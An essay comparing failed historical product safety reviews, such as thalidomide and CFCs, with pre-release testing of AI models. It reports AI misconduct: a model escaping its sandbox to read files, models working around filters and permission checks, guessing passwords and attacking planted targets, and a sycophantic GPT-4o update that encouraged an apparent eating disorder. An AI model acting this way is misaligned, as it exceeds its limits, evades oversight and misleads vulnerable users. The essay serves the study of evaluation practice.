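# Products that passed safety review and later proved catastrophic: lessons for AI evaluators

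## Five products and what clearing review meant for each

A safety review is a check for the harm a product might do, usually made before the public can buy it. Sometimes a government agency does the review and can forbid the sale. In other cases a committee, a testing laboratory or the manufacturer does it. Thalidomide, diethylstilbestrol (DES), leaded petrol, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and asbestos all reached mass use with some official or scientific assurance that they were safe. Four of them later killed or injured large numbers of people, and CFCs thinned the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

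Before an artificial intelligence (AI) developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI releases a new model, its staff and some outside testers check the model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. This practice, called pre-deployment evaluation, is only a few years old, so evaluators have a much shorter record of mistakes to learn from than medicine and industrial chemistry do.

| Product | Main use | On sale from | Reviewer | What the tests covered | Harm | Years to recognition |
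|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Sedative | 1957, West Germany | Its maker, Chemie Grünenthal | Sedation and poisoning in small animals; short-term effects in patients | Malformed limbs and organs in children whose mothers took it; nerve damage | 4 (1961) |
| DES | Synthetic oestrogen, prescribed to prevent miscarriage | 1941, US; 1947 for pregnancy | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Short-term safety in women | Rare cancers and infertility in the daughters of women who took it | 24 from the pregnancy approval (1971) |
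| Leaded petrol | Stops engine "knock" | 1923, US | US Bureau of Mines, then an expert committee | Animals breathing exhaust; garage workers and drivers | Damage to children's brains | About 50 (1970s) |
| CFCs | Refrigerant, later spray-can propellant | About 1930, US | US Bureau of Mines and Underwriters' Laboratories | Flammability; toxicity to animals that breathed the gas | Loss of stratospheric ozone | 44 in theory (1974), 55 by observation (1985) |
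| Asbestos | Insulation, fireproofing, brakes | 1870s, on an industrial scale | Nobody before sale | Nothing before sale; later, dust in factories | Lung scarring, lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs) | About 50 for scarring (1930), 80 for mesothelioma (1960) |

The last column gives the time from first sale, except for DES, to the first published evidence that later research upheld. This measure is lenient on the reviewers, because people had often raised the alarm much earlier. A chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service about lead in petrol in 1922, before it went on sale. British factory inspectors were reporting harm from asbestos dust in 1898. The first child with thalidomide injuries was born in December 1956, eleven months before the drug's launch, but nobody connected the injuries to the drug for almost five years. According to *The History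 of Thalidomide*, the father worked for Grünenthal and had received sample tablets for his wife.

### Five different kinds of clearance

Clearing review meant something quite different for each of these five products. People who write about technological risk often describe them all as having "passed safety testing", but only one received the kind of government approval that most readers will picture.

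The FDA approved DES under a 1938 US law that required drug makers to satisfy the agency that a new drug was safe before they sold it. It approved the drug in 1941 for menopausal symptoms and a few other conditions, and in 1947 it allowed makers to sell it for use in pregnancy. Both times, the FDA looked at evidence and had the power to refuse. But the law had a large gap, because makers did not have to show that a drug worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after thalidomide.

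Leaded petrol never faced a gate of this sort, and its review came after it was already on the market. In 1922 the US Surgeon General asked whether General Motors had thought about public health. The company's chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that it had given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, trace what followed. General Motors paid the Bureau of Mines, a government body, to expose animals to the fuel's exhaust. In the autumn of 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant died of poisoning from the additive, and New York State banned the sale of the fuel. The ban put pressure on the industry and the Public Health Service to show that the public was safe. The Bureau's report, which found no danger to the public, came out the day after the fifth death. (Needleman was no neutral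 chronicler. His own research on lead in children helped to bring about the phase-out. The sequence of events does not depend on his view of it.)

The Surgeon General held a one-day conference on leaded gasoline in May 1925 and appointed a committee of experts. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, provided that rules governed how people made and handled the fuel. Neither the committee nor the Public Health Service, which had convened it, could have imposed a ban. For the next forty years, the industry treated the committee's advice as clearance.

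Midgley also developed CFCs, which fairly passed laboratory tests of limited scope. Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household when they leaked, so the obvious question about a replacement was whether it would burn or poison anyone. CFCs did neither at the concentrations a leak would produce, and those results are still valid. The harm occurred in the stratosphere, where nobody in 1930 had a reason to look.

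What clearing review meant for thalidomide depends on the country. West Germany had no national law in 1957 that required proof of safety before sale, so clearance there meant mainly that Grünenthal had done some tests and was satisfied with the results. *The History of Thalidomide* was written to defend animal experiments, so it favours blaming how little testing Grünenthal did. But its central fact is hard to dispute, which is that nobody gave the drug to a pregnant animal before people took it. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey held up the application until the news from Europe arrived. The FDA did not approve thalidomide in the 1960s, but it did in 1998, for a painful complication of leprosy.

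Kelsey's delay is the nearest thing in these histories to an experiment, because two systems of review handled the same drug with very different outcomes. She became suspicious partly because British and German doctors had begun to report nerve damage in long-term users. She had not foreseen the birth defects in Europe. She could act on a general sense that the "non-toxic" sedative was not what its maker claimed because she had the authority to wait, which nobody outside the company had in West Germany.

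Asbestos was never cleared by a safety review. Mines and factories were producing it on a large scale decades before any government thought of reviewing materials. Governments later turned to limiting dust at work. Britain introduced rules for asbestos factories in 1931, after a government study found scarred lungs in a large share of textile workers, and the US Public Health Service proposed a numerical limit in 1938. These measures were meant to prevent scarring and did not address cancer. They also gave the impression that there was a known safe level of exposure. Without a pre-sale test, the asbestos case cannot show how such tests go wrong. It is more useful for understanding slow diseases and how long a harmful product can stay on sale.

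### What AI developers do before a release

The models in question are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer. When developers release a model, they publish the results of its safety tests in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a typical recent example and runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos permits more of that work and goes to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version in November, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

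Much of the card covers what the model can do, whether or not it would. In one biology test, it scored 0.58 on hard virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.22. In another, testers asked it to design DNA fragments that would evade the screening gene-synthesis companies run on orders, and it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. A model that refuses such requests will look less capable than it is, so Anthropic ran several of these tests on an earlier version without the usual safety training. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and without it a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

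Scores of this kind don't show how much the model would help a real person, so Anthropic also had specialists try to plan a chemical or biological attack with it and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, which the scale defines as saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third chemist gave it 0. With panels this small, one unreliable rating can change the result, and Anthropic reports the spread of ratings in the card.

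Other tests check how the model behaves when nobody is trying to draw out its full abilities, including whether it helps with harmful requests, misleads users, or ignores limits that someone has set. Anthropic runs an automated audit, in which software puts the model through many staged situations, and also monitors the model's work inside the company before release. Through this monitoring, Anthropic found that the model worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs covered.

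Testers also deliberately try to make the model misbehave, which is called red teaming. They may write a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse, or use prompt injection, which hides hostile instructions in a web page or file the model will read. The September card reports no jailbreak of critical severity against Fable 5.1.

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself but also brought in outsiders, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. One external partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it.

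How much an outside tester can do depends a good deal on the time available before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually clear timeline. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received revised versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first got access and four days after the final report. With OpenAI's separate filtering software switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA screening, where earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio pointed this out, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. Other outside results become public only after the model is released. The British government's AI Security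 Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, two weeks after the release.

Each large developer has its own safety framework, a policy that sets thresholds of dangerous ability and the precautions for each. Test results determine which precautions apply. Anthropic's framework has one threshold for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as over the lower threshold and under the higher one, so it applied protections that included filters to block dangerous exchanges in real time and restrictions on who may use the model without those filters.

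Crossing a capability threshold usually changes the terms of a release rather than stopping it. When GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, the company strengthened its protections and put the model on sale the same day it announced the finding, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also released the model's successor, which reached the same level in cybersecurity and the lower "High" level in biology and AI self-improvement.

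The thresholds also leave much to judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), a critic who works through each new card in detail, calls these assessments "a function of vibes" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, meaning that the company collects a lot of data and then decides how it feels. He adds that the decisions are mostly good. His main objection in November concerned a threshold that depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's own research. Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold, while METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. When an estimate is that close to the threshold, evaluators cannot decide from the test result alone.

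Of the historical reviews, the DES review is the least like this one. Laws in California and the European Union now put obligations on frontier developers, but neither jurisdiction requires an agency to approve a model before release. The closest match is probably the review of thalidomide in West Germany, with some resemblance to the 1925 lead committee. The developer runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model, while outsiders examine part of the work but cannot stop the release. The comparison is unfair to the AI companies in one respect, because they look for many more kinds of harm than Grünenthal did and publish unfavorable results. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophe from a model acting against its developers' intentions as "low", up from "very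 low". When a neurologist asked Grünenthal in 1959 whether its sedative might damage nerves, the company replied that no such side effects had come to its notice, although it had been receiving reports of cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April.

### How reviews fail, and what counts as the same failure

Eight failures turn up in these histories, roughly in the order in which a review proceeds:

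- Reviewers choose the wrong endpoint, the particular outcome that a test measures, and so nobody looks for the harm that comes.
- The tests cover users, and the harm falls on people who never use the product.
- The test cannot reveal the harm and gives a false negative, a clean result where harm exists.
- The product reaches people or uses that the tests left out, a difference called population shift.
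- The trial is too small to catch a rare harm, or ends before a delayed one appears.
- The sponsor, the company that makes the product and pays for its tests, controls the questions, the data or the publication.
- Whoever decides on release treats a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.
- Signs of harm emerge after release, and years go by before anyone withdraws the product.

Loose analogies between these products and AI are easy to draw. For example, companies pay for their own tests in both fields, but that alone proves very little. An AI case is a direct counterpart only if the same step of the review fails for the same reason and the failure is documented. For sponsor control, that would mean a documented case in which a developer's control over the testing prevented a finding from being made or disclosed. A partial counterpart involves the same step but only part of the reason, or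 has the whole mechanism in place without a documented failure. If the reason cannot apply to AI, there is no counterpart.

SecureBio found a weakness in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI changed the model before release. The weakness is documented, but the case is not a direct counterpart because no step of the review failed. If a test misses a dangerous ability for the same reason that Grünenthal's tests missed the danger to embryos, that case is a direct counterpart even if nobody has yet been harmed. The classification describes how a review fails and does not predict how bad the result will be.

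These five cases can't show how often safety reviews fail. They are famous because they ended badly, and calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many products went through comparable reviews. Five disasters would mean a failure rate of 1% if reviewers of the period cleared 500 such products, but only 0.01% if they cleared 50,000.

The same problem affects claims about causes. Sponsors paid for the tests of many drugs that turned out to be fine, so finding sponsor money in several disasters does not show that it caused them. Arguing that it did requires tracing, in each case, who asked for which change to which report and what the report's readers then failed to learn. Five cases studied closely can establish that a certain kind of failure is possible and how it happens. They are much weaker evidence about successful reviews, which rarely get written about. Kelsey's is well known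 only because thalidomide had already done its damage in Europe. If every country had held the drug back, she would have been an official who delayed a sedative, and the company could easily have called her objections a false alarm.

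## Choosing which harms to test for

A safety review starts with the choice of endpoints, such as death, weight loss or malformed limbs. A good result on one endpoint is weak evidence about the others. Thalidomide is a clear example, because it did extremely well on the endpoints its maker chose.

### What Grünenthal measured

In 1956 three Grünenthal researchers, Kunz, Keller and Mückter, published the first paper on the drug, and *The History of Thalidomide* goes through it closely. They gave mice oral doses of more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and failed to kill them. With two rival sedatives, phenobarbitone and glutethimide, 300 and 600 milligrams per kilogram were enough to kill half the mice in a group. Thalidomide also calmed the mice without exciting them first, and a sedated mouse could still cling to a slowly rotating rod. The researchers then dosed mice, rats,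 guinea pigs and rabbits for 30 days and reported that all four species tolerated the drug well. They proposed it as a sedative without the suicide risk of its competitors. (The mice survived largely because they absorbed so little of it, which nobody at Grünenthal had checked.)

A clinical report by a doctor named Jung directly followed this paper in the same journal. Jung gave 300 patients doses of 25 to 200 milligrams three times a day. He had no comparison group and did not say how long the treatment lasted. He reported that the blood of 20 patients stayed normal over four weeks and that liver tests on another 20 found nothing wrong, but he printed no figures for either. At high doses, some patients became sleepy, giddy or constipated. Widukind Lenz, the paediatrician who later helped to expose the drug, thought both papers were so poor that the journal should have rejected them.

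Lenz was right about the quality of the studies, but better versions of them would not have prevented the birth defects. If Jung had used a placebo group, followed his patients for two years and published every number, he would have had a fair chance of catching the nerve damage, which appeared in people who had taken the drug for a year or more. But he would have learned nothing about embryos unless some of his patients were pregnant and he examined their children. Grünenthal's endpoints were death, sedation, coordination, and the state of the blood and liver, none of which concerned pregnancy.

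An embryo is vulnerable to thalidomide from about the 35th to the 50th day of pregnancy, counting from the mother's last period, while its limbs and many of its organs are forming. Women who took the drug only after that could have healthy children. In one small German town, two babies with severe malformations were born on consecutive days in February 1960, and doctors eventually established that both mothers had received thalidomide between day 44 and day 46. Day 35 is only about a week after a missed period, so a woman could easily take the drug before she was sure she was pregnant.

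Thalidomide harms the fetus during a particular window of pregnancy, so Grünenthal could not have found this harm by testing animals that were not pregnant. Raising the dose, adding more species or extending the tests from 30 days to a year would not have changed that.

### The defence that nobody tested for this

The drug's suppliers later argued that safety tests at the time did not normally include pregnant animals. If that were a good defence, evaluators could learn little from this case except that standards rise after disasters.

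The main evidence against it is a study that the pharmacologist F. M. Berger published in 1954, two years before Grünenthal's paper. Berger studied meprobamate, a muscle relaxant and sedative sold as Miltown. He measured acute poisoning in rats, mice and monkeys. He gave dogs a gram a day for 60 to 75 days, tested their blood, urine and kidneys, and examined their organs afterwards. He also kept 100 rats for 15 months in five groups, two as controls and three on food containing 0.5%, 1% or 2% meprobamate. He mated the rats in the twelfth week and checked whether the newborn were normal.

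*The History of Thalidomide* concludes from this that the suppliers' claim was false, which goes a little too far. One study can't establish what companies normally did, and a writer defending animal experiments would probably pick a thorough one. But even if the claim is accurate, it is a weak defence. Berger had published the missing test for a comparable drug, meprobamate, and it took him little extra work. His rats were already eating the drug, so he only had to let them breed and look at the litters. The suppliers also expected pregnant women to take thalidomide. The American application that Frances Kelsey delayed listed insomnia in pregnancy among the drug's uses but contained no data on whether it was safe to take during pregnancy.

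It is less certain that a copy of Berger's test would have caught thalidomide. Pregnant rats given the drug lose their embryos more often than they bear malformed young, so the first sign might have been small litters, which would at least have been a reason to look further.

### The pregnancy tests Britain adopted

In April 1963, official advisers proposed an independent committee to judge whether a new drug's toxicity tests were adequate, according to Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament. The Committee on the Safety of Drugs began work that June. Its toxicity subcommittee expected makers to follow, at a minimum, the recommendations an expert panel had written for the drug industry's trade association, including a two-stage test of a drug's effects in pregnancy.

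The panel asked for tests in two species, the rabbit and either the mouse or the rat, with control groups of at least five pregnant rodents and three pregnant rabbits. It specified three doses: the highest the mother could tolerate, one large enough to have the effect doctors wanted, and one in between. Dosing ran from the first day of pregnancy to the day before term. This is longer than thalidomide would have required, but a tester who does not know what a drug does cannot know which days of pregnancy matter.

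On the day before term, the researchers killed the mothers, counted and weighed the live, dead and abnormal fetuses, and searched each uterus for resorption sites, the traces of embryos that died early. They used these results to choose doses for the main test, in which the young lived until weaning. Then they examined the young inside and out and stained the skeletons with alizarin, a red dye, to check that the bones were normal.

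*The History of Thalidomide* says there is "no doubt" that this procedure would have detected the danger. That is very likely right, since George Somers, a pharmacologist at the drug's British distributor, produced malformed limbs in rabbits within five months of the withdrawal. But a test on groups of only three and five animals could miss a weaker teratogen (a substance that causes malformations in an embryo or fetus).

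The most useful feature for AI evaluators is the broad endpoint. The panel chose to look for any death, weight loss or abnormality in the offspring. Thalidomide was best known for causing phocomelia, in which a child's hands or feet grow close to the trunk on shortened limbs. A test for short limbs alone could have caught another drug that caused the same injury, but few other harms.

Fifty years later, testing in two species was still the usual approach. Britain's Committee on Toxicity reported in 2013 that, in data on veterinary medicines, tests in rats and rabbits had together identified every chemical that caused malformations in rats, rabbits or mice. This finding measures only how well laboratory animals agree with each other, and the committee warned that no single species is a perfect model for humans.

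### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of the truth or their own good. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

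By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how its review had missed the problem. The offline evaluations, fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, "generally looked good". So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users trying to cause direct harm, along with some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror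 their users, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

A good score on the A/B test was, if anything, a warning sign of sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened the training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well when a developer asks those users whether they like it.

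OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that this one felt slightly off. None of them called the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the favourable test results over their unease, a decision it later called wrong. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake in the whole affair. It was certainly a mistake, but it was much easier to make because nobody had measured sycophancy, so the testers had only a vague impression to set against several favourable measurements.

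In both the GPT-4o and thalidomide cases, reviewers did not test for a known kind of harm, although they had the means to do so. OpenAI documented its omission in its own account. The consequences were very different, and thalidomide stayed on sale in West Germany for four years, while the GPT-4o update lasted about four days. But OpenAI had less excuse than Grünenthal for its choice of what to test for, because its staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

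### How emotional reliance became a standard test

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy to its release tests. It released GPT-5 in August, and did not announce until October that it would add a related harm, emotional reliance, to its standard safety tests for future models. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced the change, also added mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as an attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of it, which would be 750,000 of the 500 million users ChatGPT had that April.

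OpenAI then ran the new tests on the version of GPT-5 it offered in August and published the scores in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The model's answers complied with company policy about half the time on emotional reliance (0.507) and about a quarter of the time on delusions, psychosis and mania (0.273). On the eleven older test categories, such as harassment and extremism, it scored between 0.653 and 0.933.

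Some of this gap arises because OpenAI builds its tests from conversations that existing models handle badly. Low scores on a new test are therefore expected, and the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But OpenAI built the older tests to be hard as well, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that its staff had spent longer training models against the harms they were already measuring.

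OpenAI had earlier reported, in *Helping people when they need it most*, that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. A model can improve that much and still fail most of a hard test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, cites legal filings to argue that OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 for such behaviour was woefully inadequate. Filings from people suing the company are hardly neutral, but OpenAI's own retrospective scores also suggest that the testing was inadequate.

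The October version of GPT-5 scored 0.976 on emotional reliance and 0.926 on mental health in automated tests. Clinicians who compared its answers with GPT-4o's found a smaller gain, with 42% fewer undesirable responses on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on mental health. The two comparisons use different baselines, so they do not contradict each other. An evaluator should probably trust the clinicians more, because a developer can unintentionally train a model towards an automated test. But even the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so evaluators who choose to test for a harm must still work out how to measure it.

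### What current system cards measure

Release documents now commonly cover harms of this kind. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users react to what the model writes, and OpenAI scores every reply, whereas its standard tests score only the last one. For users under 18, OpenAI also runs separate tests covering emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, sexual content, gore, age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

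xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) lists sycophancy, along with overconfidence, among the non-catastrophic harmful tendencies to measure. Anthropic investigated sycophancy in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 and covers it alongside conversations about suicide in *Protecting well being of users*. The September card for Mythos 5.1 has sections on disordered eating, child safety and election integrity.

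Outsiders have begun to test for the same harms. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation that used more than 50,000 simulated conversations to test 77 model variants for 14 behaviours related to mental health. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. Transluce found that newer models respond much better to a user in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle when suicide comes up in fiction or roleplay.

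### Finding the endpoints that are missing

An evaluator can look for missing endpoints in the record of similar products, testers' unexplained observations, and reports of harm from earlier releases.

The easiest place to start is with similar products. The evaluator lists the most similar ones, what their makers measured and what went wrong with them, then writes beside each item either the test that covers it or the reason for leaving it out. Grünenthal was already comparing thalidomide with other sedatives, and including meprobamate would have put effects on offspring on the list. For a chatbot, the comparison should include the developer's previous models, competitors' models and companion apps. Several AI developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, a resource Grünenthal lacked. An evaluator can go through those rules line by line and mark each one that has no release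 test. In April 2025, this would have shown that OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no release test for it.

When a tester feels that something is off, somebody should try to measure it before the release decision. That means asking for the conversations that prompted the remark, looking for what they have in common, giving it a provisional name, and writing a few dozen prompts likely to bring it out. Running these prompts on both the new model and its predecessor shows whether the behavior has changed. The result will be rough, but OpenAI had no such measurement to consider alongside its A/B test.

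Anthropic did something similar while training Mythos 5.1. Staff reading through the model's work noticed that a few training tasks presented a login screen without supplying a password, and so rewarded the model for guessing one. They could have just removed the faulty tasks from later runs, but they also built a test from environments without the fault. Every Claude model they tried guessed at passwords in every run, which showed that the behavior wasn't limited to the faulty tasks. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the restriction.

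Reports of harm after release should also lead to new tests. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of car regulators, who first blamed drivers for accidents, later looked at how well a car protects the people inside it, and in Europe eventually added pedestrians and cyclists. In 2026, OpenAI based a test on an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident had centred on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second target in the surrounding test equipment that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

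Evaluators who rely on incident reports risk testing only for the last accident. OpenAI warns that its planted targets cover only two services in one unusual kind of task. The British panel addressed this problem by defining the endpoint as a class of harm, and the same approach would have helped after the GPT-4o update. The complaint in the news was flattery, which is one example of harm to users who have no bad intentions and like the product. Emotional reliance and the reinforcement of delusions also belong to that class, so an evaluator who had written it down in May could have had tests for both before GPT-5 came out in August.

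### The objection that no list is complete

British officials made this objection in the year after thalidomide's withdrawal, in advice printed in Hansard (1962). They warned that a drug might show no toxic effects in animals, "however complete the experimental testing", and still harm some people. Their examples included thalidomide in pregnancy and chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that destroys the bone marrow of a very small number of patients. Chloramphenicol fits the warning much better. Thalidomide was an odd choice, because Somers had reproduced the harm in rabbits six months earlier.

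The objection is correct as far as it goes, and CFCs are the obvious example. It applies more strongly to AI than to drugs because, as Weidinger and colleagues observe, developers deliberately leave AI systems open to almost any use, which makes it hard to define what to measure. Anthropic lists blind spots in its automated audit, including limited coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. When it had another of its models review a draft of the September assessment, that model found that the list omitted gaps staff had discussed internally. Anthropic replied that the main omitted gap concerned behaviours too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise, which it regards as an inherent limit of such testing.

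Evaluators can't foresee every harm, but that is a poor reason to leave out harms that a colleague or competitor has already described. The reviews of thalidomide and the GPT-4o update each needed to test for only one more harm, and in both cases somebody had already written about it.

A better argument against long lists is that they take time and produce more false alarms. When testers have only weeks between first access and release, as SecureBio did, every added test takes time from another. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, 64% of harmless models will fail at least one. So evaluators have to choose, and it makes sense to favour harms that are severe, hard to reverse or already recorded for a similar product.

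Evaluators can publish a list of the harms they chose not to test for, with their reasons, next to the results. OpenAI has admitted that its release notes for the April update did not say enough about what had changed. It could also have helped readers by stating that nobody had measured whether this version flattered users more than the last.

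## Testing for harm to people who never use the product

The reviewers of CFCs were right that a leak would not hurt the people in the room, but CFCs harmed people who had never owned a refrigerator or a spray can.

### The tests CFCs passed

The first commercial CFC was dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon 12, which consists of a carbon atom bonded to two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) reported on it for the Bureau of Mines in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*. Midgley suggested the study on behalf of Frigidaire, General Motors' refrigerator company, and advised the researchers during it. Robert Kehoe, a defender of leaded petrol, helped to plan it. The Bureau had good reason to concentrate on poisoning, because many fluorine compounds are toxic and the public had never breathed an organic one on a large scale. The makers chose Freon 12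 for commercial use based on early results, while the Bureau was still determining what concentrations would kill an animal and how quickly.

Underwriters' Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, tested Freon 12 on guinea pigs in a chamber, exposing each group of 12 to a different concentration. Its staff removed surviving animals three at a time, after five minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, and watched them or examined their organs over the next two to ten days. They tested the existing refrigerants in the same way. At a concentration of 0.5% to 1%, sulphur dioxide killed or seriously injured guinea pigs within five minutes, and ammonia did so within half an hour. Guinea pigs could breathe air containing 20% Freon 12 for two hours without injury, although they began to twitch and tremble at about that level.

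This was a sound way to test whether a leak was dangerous. The exposures were short and heavy, like those of a householder, repairman or firefighter near a broken pipe, and the testers could compare the new gas with the ones it would replace. The safety margin was also very large, since filling a 30-cubic-metre kitchen to 20% would take about 30 kilograms of Freon 12, many times what a household refrigerator holds.

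Later research supports the original finding. According to the National Academies' *Fluorocarbon 12*, two volunteers breathed the gas at 0.1% for two and a half hours with no ill effect, and rats and mice that breathed up to 0.5% for two years showed no sign of cancer from it. People have died from inhaling CFCs to get high, because very high concentrations disturb the heart's rhythm, but that is a different hazard from a leak.

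### How a stable gas reaches the ozone layer

CFCs such as Freon 12 are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. They don't burn, and people breathe them out unchanged. Their low reactivity also means that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (Rowland, 1995) describes how the air normally gets rid of a gas. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases such as chlorine, but CFCs are transparent to the light that reaches the ground. Rain removes gases that dissolve easily, such as hydrogen chloride, but CFCs barely dissolve. Most other gases contain bonds between carbon and hydrogen, which reactive molecules in the air attack, but Freon 12 has no hydrogen.

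Freon 12 stays in the air and spreads around the planet. An average molecule crosses between the northern and southern hemispheres at least 20 times. Eventually it drifts up to 25 or 30 kilometres, above most of the oxygen and ozone that shield the air below from the most energetic ultraviolet light. There, that light splits off a chlorine atom. Only a tiny fraction of the gas is that high at any moment, so an average molecule survives for about a century.

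The loose chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃), and the product reacts with a single oxygen atom (O):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, these reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react again. Rowland estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before something removes it. The world was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

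CFCs reached the stratosphere because nothing destroyed them on the way up. Invention & Technology's *Thomas Midgley And The Law Of Unintended Consequences* wrongly attributes the damage to bad luck, claiming that CFCs happened to have exactly the right weight to get trapped in the ozone layer. Moving air carries heavy and light gases up into the stratosphere at the same rate.

### From the 1974 argument to the Montreal Protocol

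In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock took air samples on a voyage from England to Antarctica, using an extremely sensitive detector he had invented. Every sample contained CFC-11, a close relative of Freon 12. The total in the atmosphere roughly matched all the CFC-11 that manufacturers had ever made. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what would eventually happen to the gas. In 1973 he took up the question with Mario Molina, who had just joined his research group. Neither had much experience in atmospheric chemistry.

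Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. They calculated that even if manufacturers held production constant, CFCs in the air would rise to between 10 and 30 times their 1974 level. They also warned that any ozone loss would worsen for some time after people first noticed it, because CFCs already released would still be drifting up to the stratosphere.

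The manufacturers replied that this was an unproven hypothesis. DuPont, the largest of them, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but it opposed a ban based only on a calculation. That was a reasonable position for a few months, since nobody had yet measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons to collect air, and the amount of CFC-11 at each height agreed closely with the prediction. The concentration in the northern hemisphere rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979. Chemists would expect roughly that increase if no undiscovered process lower in the atmosphere was removing the gas, a possibility critics could still raise after the balloon flights.

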